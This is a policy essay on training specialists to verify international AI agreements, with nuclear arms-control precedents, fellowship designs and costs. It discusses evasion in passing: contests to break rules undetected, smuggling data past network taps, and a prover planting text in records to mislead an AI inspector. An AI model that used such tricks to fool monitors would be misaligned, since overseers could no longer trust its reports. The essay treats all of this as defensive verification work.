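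Harack and colleagues expect that checks on data centres will take a few years to develop. If the METR trend continued for three years, task length would double ten times, from 27 hours to about 27,000, or nearly 14 years of one person's full-time work. The trend may not last that long, but a student who starts a doctorate on verification today would finish in about five years, and the field might be unrecognisable by then.

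Rapid progress in AI would also make a fixed limit outdated. A kiloton was the same in 1990 as in 1974, so the limit on underground tests never needed adjusting for scientific progress. A limit on the computing used to train AI models would need adjusting, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If they halved it every year, the limit would have to fall to about 3 percent of its original level within five years to keep covering models of the same ability. Negotiators would have to agree on each reduction or write an automatic rule for it at the start.

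However, much of verification doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Random re-runs, for instance, catch false log entries just as often whether the model is weak or strong. Data centres take years to build, and chips stay in use for years. An education in statistics, hardware and security will therefore stay useful longer than familiarity with any one design.

The objection is also partly circular. The laboratory employees who signed the July 2026 letter wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, and a working agreement to do so would give more time to train verifiers. But the first such agreement would need some verifiers already in place. That favours recruiting people who already have most of the skills, as the UN did for Iraq, over relying on new doctorates.

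Demand is the weaker half of the fourth premise. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026. Their governments agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). AI also came up during Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House that month, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

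A notification system needs a telephone line and someone to answer it, but no chip inspections. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested an even less demanding approach in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Under this approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country works on safety at home. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to go further and use the official dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. Daley's imagined agreement, under which each side would declare large training runs, is about the least ambitious arrangement that would employ many verifiers. The two governments have not reached such an agreement.

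### Chinese counterparts

Participants at the Berkeley workshop noticed a shortage of Chinese treaty-verification specialists. This matters because the Chinese government is unlikely to trust a device that its own experts have never tried to break. Hatz reports that Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, and found that sharing information about the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing something sensitive.

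Some Chinese scholars have begun to write about the problem. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues for cryptographic evidence about AI systems. Dong writes that a developer can already prove to an outsider that something happened without giving away a model's weights or data, and that tamper-evident records could show which model ran and what it did. According to a commentary from CISS, Tsinghua's centre for international security, American and Chinese views on AI safety are starting to converge, including among the heads of the leading laboratories.

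On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by twelve authors, including the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and discusses how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that can be checked. It presents three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. It also discusses how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust.

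The joint paper suggests that such work is acceptable in both countries, but it doesn't show that China has a verification community. The joint paper and the Tsinghua articles are policy writing, and none of them shows a Chinese team building a network tap or attacking an American one. However, the Berkeley participants may not have known about work published only in Chinese. China has plenty of cryptographers and chip engineers, but it lacks people who apply these skills to treaties.

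*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification as one of the more suitable subjects for joint research and cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent. In 1988 each side could send staff from its own weapons laboratory, whereas the organizers of an AI equivalent would first have to find Chinese participants.

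### What a few chosen cases can show

A single case can prove that something is possible. The superpowers revealed where their nuclear weapon bases were, which disproves the claim that rivals never disclose such things. Baker's argument depends mostly on this kind of inference, which is sound. But a few cases can't show how often something happens, and they rarely show what caused it. Hatz passes on historians' warnings that nobody can rerun the Cold War without a given treaty or programme, and that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from.

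Clean records can also mislead. Baker reports that the strongest system of each of his three types has had no known major failure. But if each system had a 30 percent chance of a major failure during its lifetime, all three would still avoid one about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Baker could also count only the failures that came to light, as the one in Iraq did after the 1991 war.

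Hatz's review has a different weakness. She searched for works in English that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, and left out those that only discuss the analogy. A work that found no lessons in the comparison would probably not be among the 43, so the review can show what people use the analogy for, but is poor evidence of how often it helps.

The studies also differ on what kind of checking to expect. Wan and colleagues predict that AI agreements will rely on reports and on inspections triggered by particular events, because deep access to systems and training data is hard to arrange and justify. Wasil and colleagues say any agreement needs robust verification, and their main cautionary example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which relied on countries to report on themselves. Both could be right, in which case the first AI agreement would have the same weakness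 as that convention.

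## What a training pipeline for AI verification would require

Governments can strengthen a weak agreement later only if people have already built the verification tools and can explain them to negotiators. The nuclear record suggests that a pipeline for training such people needs seven parts: long-term university posts, mid-career fellowships, testbeds, a government employer, advisers attached to delegations, joint work with the other side's scientists, and independent funding. AI verification has partial versions of most of these, most of them set up for other purposes.

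### University posts and fellowships

MacArthur's 2002 funding for security-minded scientists produced at least one lasting post, at Cornell. No university seems to have created a similar post for AI verification. The closest American programme is run jointly by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the National Science Foundation (NSF). DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes university-led teams that will work on 15 problems, using computing power and models from the big AI companies. The problems cover making AI systems understandable to their operators, keeping them under human control, and making them hard to attack. Some of this work would help a verifier who already had a rival's model to examine, but none of the three areas includes finding out what a rival's chips are doing.

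DARPA also plans to revise the list of problems every six months. That suits a fast-moving technology, but the list would change about ten times during a doctorate. This is also not a good time for American universities to create posts with their own money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that overall federal research funding will fall in 2027 despite the new AI money. So a donor would probably have to pay for a verification professor for many years and check that the post was new.

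Fellowships are quicker to set up. About half the science fellows in Stanford's version changed careers. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, now runs the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator for mid-career national-security professionals. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes the first group's week in the San Francisco Bay Area and argues that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to understand each other's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces another group, whose subjects include how the government tests AI models and how to build an AI safety workforce.

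Both schemes teach or employ people on the policy side. A chip engineer who wants to learn how treaties work has no equivalent course, and recruitment is still informal. *If you can't trust then verify*, an online explanation of one verification design, refers readers to a volunteer page and warns that many parts of the design need extensive work.

### Hardware that trainees can break

Trainees at Los Alamos can handle a can of real plutonium. The equivalent for AI verification is a rack of current chips, which can cost over $3 million. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. It therefore proposes an AI Verification Consortium, in which government, industry and charities would collect hardware from AI and cloud companies and let researchers tamper with it. The consortium would also give grants, set deadlines for particular tools, advise diplomats and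 organize a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

IFP says charities could run the consortium alone, but expects that only the government could persuade rival AI companies to cooperate closely. It admits that foreign governments might trust the resulting tools less, but accepts this in order to start quickly. This distrust may be a bigger problem than IFP acknowledges, because the consortium would eventually have to open at least one testbed to Chinese engineers.

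The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, already has an AI consortium whose job is different. One of the six areas of work NIST lists for the consortium has "verification" in its title. There the word means checking that an AI system meets its design requirements, which a developer does for its own benefit or its customers'.

IFP also wants two sorts of prize. Small prizes would go to anyone who solved a clearly defined problem, such as recognising a training run from its power use when the operator is trying to disguise it. Another candidate is making zero-knowledge proofs faster. An industry contest called ZPrize paid out over $4 million for speeding up this kind of cryptography. Average speedups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and the best was 150 times. The proof that took one chip 803 seconds would take 71 seconds at 11.3 times the speed and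 about five at 150 times. But the ZPrize entrants worked on other calculations, and nobody knows whether the gains would carry over.

The larger prize would be a contest in cheating:

1. AI companies and governments suggest agreements they might one day want.
2. Teams from companies and national AI institutes submit verification systems. Judges look for weaknesses in the designs and choose the best.
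3. Each chosen team gets a small cluster, using less than a megawatt, and runs real AI work on it.
4. The teams agree on a mock rule, for example that they may run finished models but not train new ones.
5. A team wins money by breaking the rule without being caught, or by proving that another team broke it.

This would be excellent training, because every team would have to act as both prover and verifier. Teams would also have a reason to cheat, which nobody had in Britain's practice inspections. IFP concedes that no contest would match a determined intelligence service. A contest would also probably miss methods such as blackmailing an employee, which is one reason for having judges examine the designs first. The small prizes would do less for training, since they pay only after success and offer no hardware. They suit researchers who already have a salary and a laboratory.

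Finally, IFP wants DARPA to build complete prototypes and the NSF to fund the science behind them, perhaps through X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative that needs no new vote in Congress. IFP cites Project Vela as the precedent and describes it as a project to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty. Vela began in 1959, four years before the treaty, so its history supports the case for starting early better than IFP's summary does. AI Forge also brought DARPA and the NSF together, but on other subjects.

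The largest recent gift of computing was also for other work. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British AI safety researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) says the aim is to support academic work on the safety of AI agents. British cloud companies will supply the computing. A student could use it to practise re-execution, but cloud customers normally can't open the server or tap its cables.

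### A government employer

For 38 years an American could make a career at ACDA. The closest equivalent the US government has for AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office within NIST. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the office's tasks, which include testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assessing foreign AI systems and helping industry write standards. The list doesn't mention verifying an international agreement. It does include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which could conflict with advising on negotiations to limit American companies.

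CAISSI is also an unstable employer. It had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, by IFP's count, and a third of that came from a loan. Its director resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to another outlet's report relayed by Reuters (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). By November the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Officials there were also asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about CAISSI's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

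A link to the White House is not bad in itself. ACDA's director had access to the president, and IFP wants CAISSI to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. But Congress established ACDA by law. A House committee approved a bill in June that would do the same for CAISSI and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), though a committee vote is an early step. IFP wants Congress to provide at least $84 million a year and has proposed a staff of 184.

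Britain has a steadier office. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, with bringing top technical people into government on lower salaries than companies pay. tomsmilton wants it to set up a verification team on the model of its existing teams for attacking AI systems and for alignment, and suggests the following order:

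1. AISI reviews the pilots that already exist and tries to defeat them, which needs no outside grants.
2. It asks Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers which tools they most want.
3. It gives small grants to new groups, perhaps jointly with ARIA, a British research funding agency.
4. It hires its own engineers, who work with the government's cybersecurity centre.
5. It hosts joint experiments with companies and other governments.

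Milton has an obvious interest, since his firm would be among the first that AISI reviewed and might win grants later. His best argument is that ministers who have to decide whether to rely on a verification device need advice from someone other than its sellers, and this argument doesn't depend on his interest.

The main weakness of the British plan is access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI can't legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. A verification team would also want to see inside data centres, which is a bigger request. Milton suggests starting with computers that the state already controls or influences, such as the Isambard supercomputer and the data centres planned for Britain's AI Growth Zones.

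Neither government appears to have adopted these proposals by early December 2026. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists two related programmes as open for funding, but the one Milton mentions, Safeguarded AI, focuses on mathematical guarantees about AI systems. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia could provide the verification. Both countries are American allies, so China might not accept either as a neutral checker, but each could train its own people.

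### Advisers and Chinese colleagues

In 1958 several members of the American team in Geneva had to learn one another's subjects in little more than five weeks. Panda and McKeon want to assemble technical advisers on AI early and propose an expert verification exchange. They think good engineering can still fail at the stage of "translating it to diplomatic agreement and durable institutions". They also think the nuclear and AI communities talk to each other too little.

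An exchange like this would be cheap, and both sides could learn from it. Someone who negotiated START inspections could show AI engineers how a vague definition leads to a dispute ten years later. The engineers could explain why an inventory of chips gives little information about how they have been used, which an inspector accustomed to weighing plutonium might not expect.

Advisers could also start work now. IFP recommends that Washington and Beijing use their new AI dialogue to discuss which verification tools they would accept, and whether to check each other directly or go through a third party. One or two engineers on each delegation would be enough at first. They might help most by asking their own ministers how much secret computing would defeat the purpose of an agreement, because every estimate of how many chips or re-runs a verifier needs depends on the answer.

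For contact with Chinese engineers, the best models are the summer school that Princeton and a Moscow institute started in 1989 and the joint field trials of the same period. Existing official contacts mostly leave China out. An international network of government AI institutes met in Seoul in July, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including Kenya and the European Union but not China. Britain and Canada are exploring staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Allies can learn a good deal from each other through such contacts, but not how to check a country they distrust. IFP wants the international network to work with China on verification techniques.

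A joint trial need not give China access to hardware it can't already buy, because it could use Nvidia's H200 chip, which the United States has approved for sale there. Amodo's pilot in Sheffield already runs on H200s. IFP lists these sales among the gaps it wants Congress to close, but while they continue, a mixed group could run a published model on an H200 server and take turns hiding a forbidden job and looking for it.

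The teams would still reveal how good they were at cheating, and each might hold back its best methods, as the Soviet Union sealed the American seismographs in Kazakhstan before each nuclear test. Joint trials would therefore catch ordinary flaws, but each government would also need to test the same equipment in private.

### Getting inside the companies

AI companies own most of the secrets in their field, so a trainee needs the companies' consent to see them. But much of the training requires no secrets. Trainees can learn to build a tap, rerun a job or attack a chip's secure boot using purchased hardware and published models. The Los Alamos classes for foreign inspectors work similarly.

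Realistic data is harder to get. A company's record of its computing jobs would show a trainee how messy such logs are, but it also contains customers' requests and research plans. One solution is for the trainee to write a program that tests one claim about the log and returns only the answer. Unlike a human inspector, the program can be built to retain nothing else. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic all inspected a piece of code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them, without any party seeing the others' data. Everyone still has to be sure that the computer is running the code they inspected, which again requires trusting the chip.

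A trainee has to spend time with engineers to learn how they run a large cluster, including what goes wrong and what they leave out of the records. The nearest working example is the outside evaluators who now work inside two AI companies. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), comparing the evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

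| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six staff from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can | Whatever falls within the scope agreed with each group |
| What they can publish | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

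Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Both schemes are voluntary, and the companies chose whom to admit. The four groups specialise in testing or interpreting AI models, so a verification trainee would need different permissions, such as access to network diagrams and power records.

The limits on publication would also affect verification more than they affect ordinary safety reports. If a fellow finds that an operator can get data past a certain kind of tap, the company might reasonably consider the details confidential, but a rival government relying on that tap needs to know that it failed. A workable rule would let the company remove descriptions of its equipment but not the test result, and would cap any delay in publication. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish, and the same period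 might work here.

Government posts are another way for trainees to get access to AI developers' models. NIST (2026) says that developers often give CAISSI models with safeguards reduced or removed, that its agreements allow tests in classified settings, and that evaluators from other agencies can take part. A fellow seconded to an agency could join such a test, which a university student normally couldn't. Neither route is likely to be open to a Chinese engineer, so joint work would have to stay on the testbeds.

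### A two-year fellowship

One programme could combine several of these parts. It might admit ten people a year: six engineers with at least five years' experience in chips, networks or computer security; two people with recent doctorates in cryptography or statistics; and two people from arms control or safeguards inspection.

| Months | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Testbed | A course in sampling, hardware security and treaty drafting. Instructors secretly run forbidden jobs, and the fellows try to find them |
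| 4 to 9 | Testbed | Pairs build one verification tool each |
| 10 to 12 | Testbed, with a visit to an AI company | Each pair attacks another pair's tool and publishes the result |
| 13 to 21 | Government office | Fellows advise officials who work on AI agreements |
| 22 to 24 | Testbed and a joint summer school | Fellows teach the new intake and take part in a mock negotiation with foreign participants |

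A network engineer who has spent eight years designing switches for a cloud company might build a gateway that records hashes of everything leaving a small cluster. Two other fellows then spend three months smuggling data past it, and she learns which of her assumptions were wrong. An American would best spend the second year in one of the State Department's arms-control bureaus, because CAISI's task list doesn't include treaties. A British fellow could go to AISI.

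There, she would mainly write short notes for officials. In a good one, she might write that the gateway would stop anyone from removing a large trained model within a year but wouldn't stop them from removing a few pages of text, and that it can't detect a second cluster in another building.

Afterwards she might join a national laboratory, an AI institute or a verification firm, or return to the cloud company. Returning to the company would be acceptable as long as she stays available. The programme could pay former fellows for two weeks' work a year on the testbed and keep a list of people a delegation can call on. A government could then assemble a team quickly without employing forty specialists during years when there are no negotiations.

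### What Ford's money would buy

The $4.5 million that the Ford Foundation set aside for nuclear arms-control centres in 1973 is worth $33–34 million today, after adjusting for US consumer prices. Milton estimates that total spending on technical AI verification for international agreements has been under £15 million (about $20 million), and possibly as little as a third of that. The foundation therefore committed between 1.7 and 5 times as much in one decision as has ever been spent on this kind of AI verification.

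| Money | Value in 2026 dollars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vela Uniform, one year's spending around 1961 | Over $700 million | Detecting underground tests |
| Ford's grants of 1973 | $33 million to $34 million | Training arms-control scholars and scientists |
| AI verification, all years to August 2026 | $7 million to $20 million | Building tools for international agreements |
| CAISSI, 2026 | $15 million | All the office's work, mainly on AI models |
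| Nvidia's British pledge, five years | $250 million in computing | Safety of AI agents |

The comparison with Ford makes AI verification look better off than it is, because Ford paid to train people in a field where the government had already spent enormous sums on the science. AI verification has had no government research program like Vela, and the little money it has received has had to cover research, equipment and salaries.

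The fellowship would cost roughly $32 million over five years, so Ford's grant would just cover it. Forty fellows, in four intakes of ten, would cost $16 million, assuming $200,000 a year for each fellow, including travel and overheads. Six instructors and engineers at $250,000 a year would add $7.5 million. Two racks, one bought at the start and one in the third year to keep up with new chips, would cost $6 million, and power, repairs and older servers perhaps $2.5 million.

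That comes to $800,000 per fellow. If half stayed in the field, roughly the rate for Stanford's science fellows, each specialist would have cost $1.6 million. That is more than four times the approximately $380,000 that the Berkeley nuclear consortium spent for each graduate who took a laboratory or government job, though the consortium had an advantage because national laboratories already owned the detectors and the plutonium. Even so, adding twenty specialists to the 15 full-time engineers in Milton's count would more than double the total, and the programme would also produce tools and a record of which ones withstood attack.

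Running the programme permanently at this rate, about $6.4 million a year, would require a $160 million endowment with 4 percent spent each year. No foundation has offered that, so a more likely start is a five- or six-year grant, long enough for a student to finish a doctorate. Its terms would name verification as the subject so that the programme doesn't drift from it, as Harvard's centre did.

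Fellows would have to look for flaws in Nvidia's chips and AI companies' data centres, so a programme that depended on donations from those companies would have a reason to look less hard. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI companies currently produce their own safety evaluations or choose the outside firms that do them. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. If one is created, it could handle company donations to verification training in the same way. Companies could also give hardware to a shared testbed without choosing the fellows or seeing their results first.

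### How much of the work AI could do

If AI can do much of this work, the field may need fewer people than its advocates think. The best evidence so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), which describes how Anthropic, working with its partner Theorem, had Claude write mathematical proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude sometimes had to repair bugs in the software first. People have long been able to write such proofs, but very slowly. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years, which would cost $4 million at $200,000 per person-year.

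These proofs suit a treaty unusually well because a computer can check each one step by step. Each government could run the checking program on its own machines, without having to trust Claude, Anthropic or the other government's engineers. The gateway on a network tap is an obvious candidate for such a proof, because it reads messages from an operator who may be hostile, and a memory error in the software that reads them could let the operator take control of the device.

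However, a proof covers only what its authors specified. One of Anthropic's examples shows that test programs built from a library, running one task at a time, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, a sabotaged chip or a signal leaking through the power cable. People still have to choose which property to prove, and a proof can be valid even if they choose the wrong one.

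IFP describes a more ambitious use, in which an AI inspector trusted by both sides would read the secret records, report only whether the prover had kept the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. This could reduce the conflict between certainty and secrecy that Daley describes. But the prover could plant text in the records to mislead the system, and IFP expects a constant contest between such tricks and the defences against them. China and the United States would also have to agree on a model, and each is unlikely to accept one made by a company from the other country.

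AI will probably take over much of the coding, the search for flaws and the sorting of logs, for both verifiers and cheats. Some jobs will stay with people for longer. Somebody has to open a server in front of both sides and confirm that it matches the drawing. Before accusing another government, ministers will want an adviser they can question and who will face consequences for being wrong. Rivals also learn about each other through their experts, as Soviet and American physicists did in Nevada and Kazakhstan. The fellowship should therefore spend less time writing software than it would have a few years ago, and more time stating exactly what a tool must prove and attacking tools that AI has written.

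### Engineers first, professors as well

A student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish around 2032. IFP notes that OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that a simple METR forecast has over 99 percent of AI research tasks automated in 2032. If these dates are even roughly right, the first graduates would finish after the most important decisions have been made. Professors also cannot yet teach which verification methods will work, because nobody knows. These are arguments for a donor to ignore universities and spend everything on building tools now.

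The objection is a good reason not to rely on new doctorates, but a much weaker argument against training in general, because the first posts could go to people who already have most of the skills. A security engineer mainly lacks experience of checking a hostile government, and the fellowship's three-month opening course could teach the basics.

Former weapons inspectors have the opposite strengths. They have dealt with false declarations and obstructive hosts, but few could read a chip's layout. Gromoll blames seven-year contracts for driving people out of the inspection agencies, but these contracts also leave experienced inspectors looking for other work. Teams that pair the two kinds of specialist could be ready within a year, whereas the fellowship takes two years. The UN built its Iraq teams in much this way.

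Pay is an obstacle, since a good security engineer can earn far more at an AI company. AISI's record suggests that some will accept less for a few years if the work is interesting enough. The number of nuclear verification veterans is also shrinking, so anyone who wants to record what they know should do it soon.

University posts would do little for a negotiation in 2028, but they would give experts an independence from the government that retrained engineers lack. Because Lynn Sykes worked for Columbia rather than the government, he could tell Congress that the government was overestimating the size of Soviet tests. An engineer on a two-year government contract would be badly placed to tell that government it had accused China unfairly. Sykes was also using instruments and data that Vela had paid for about twenty years earlier, before anyone knew what the dispute would be about.
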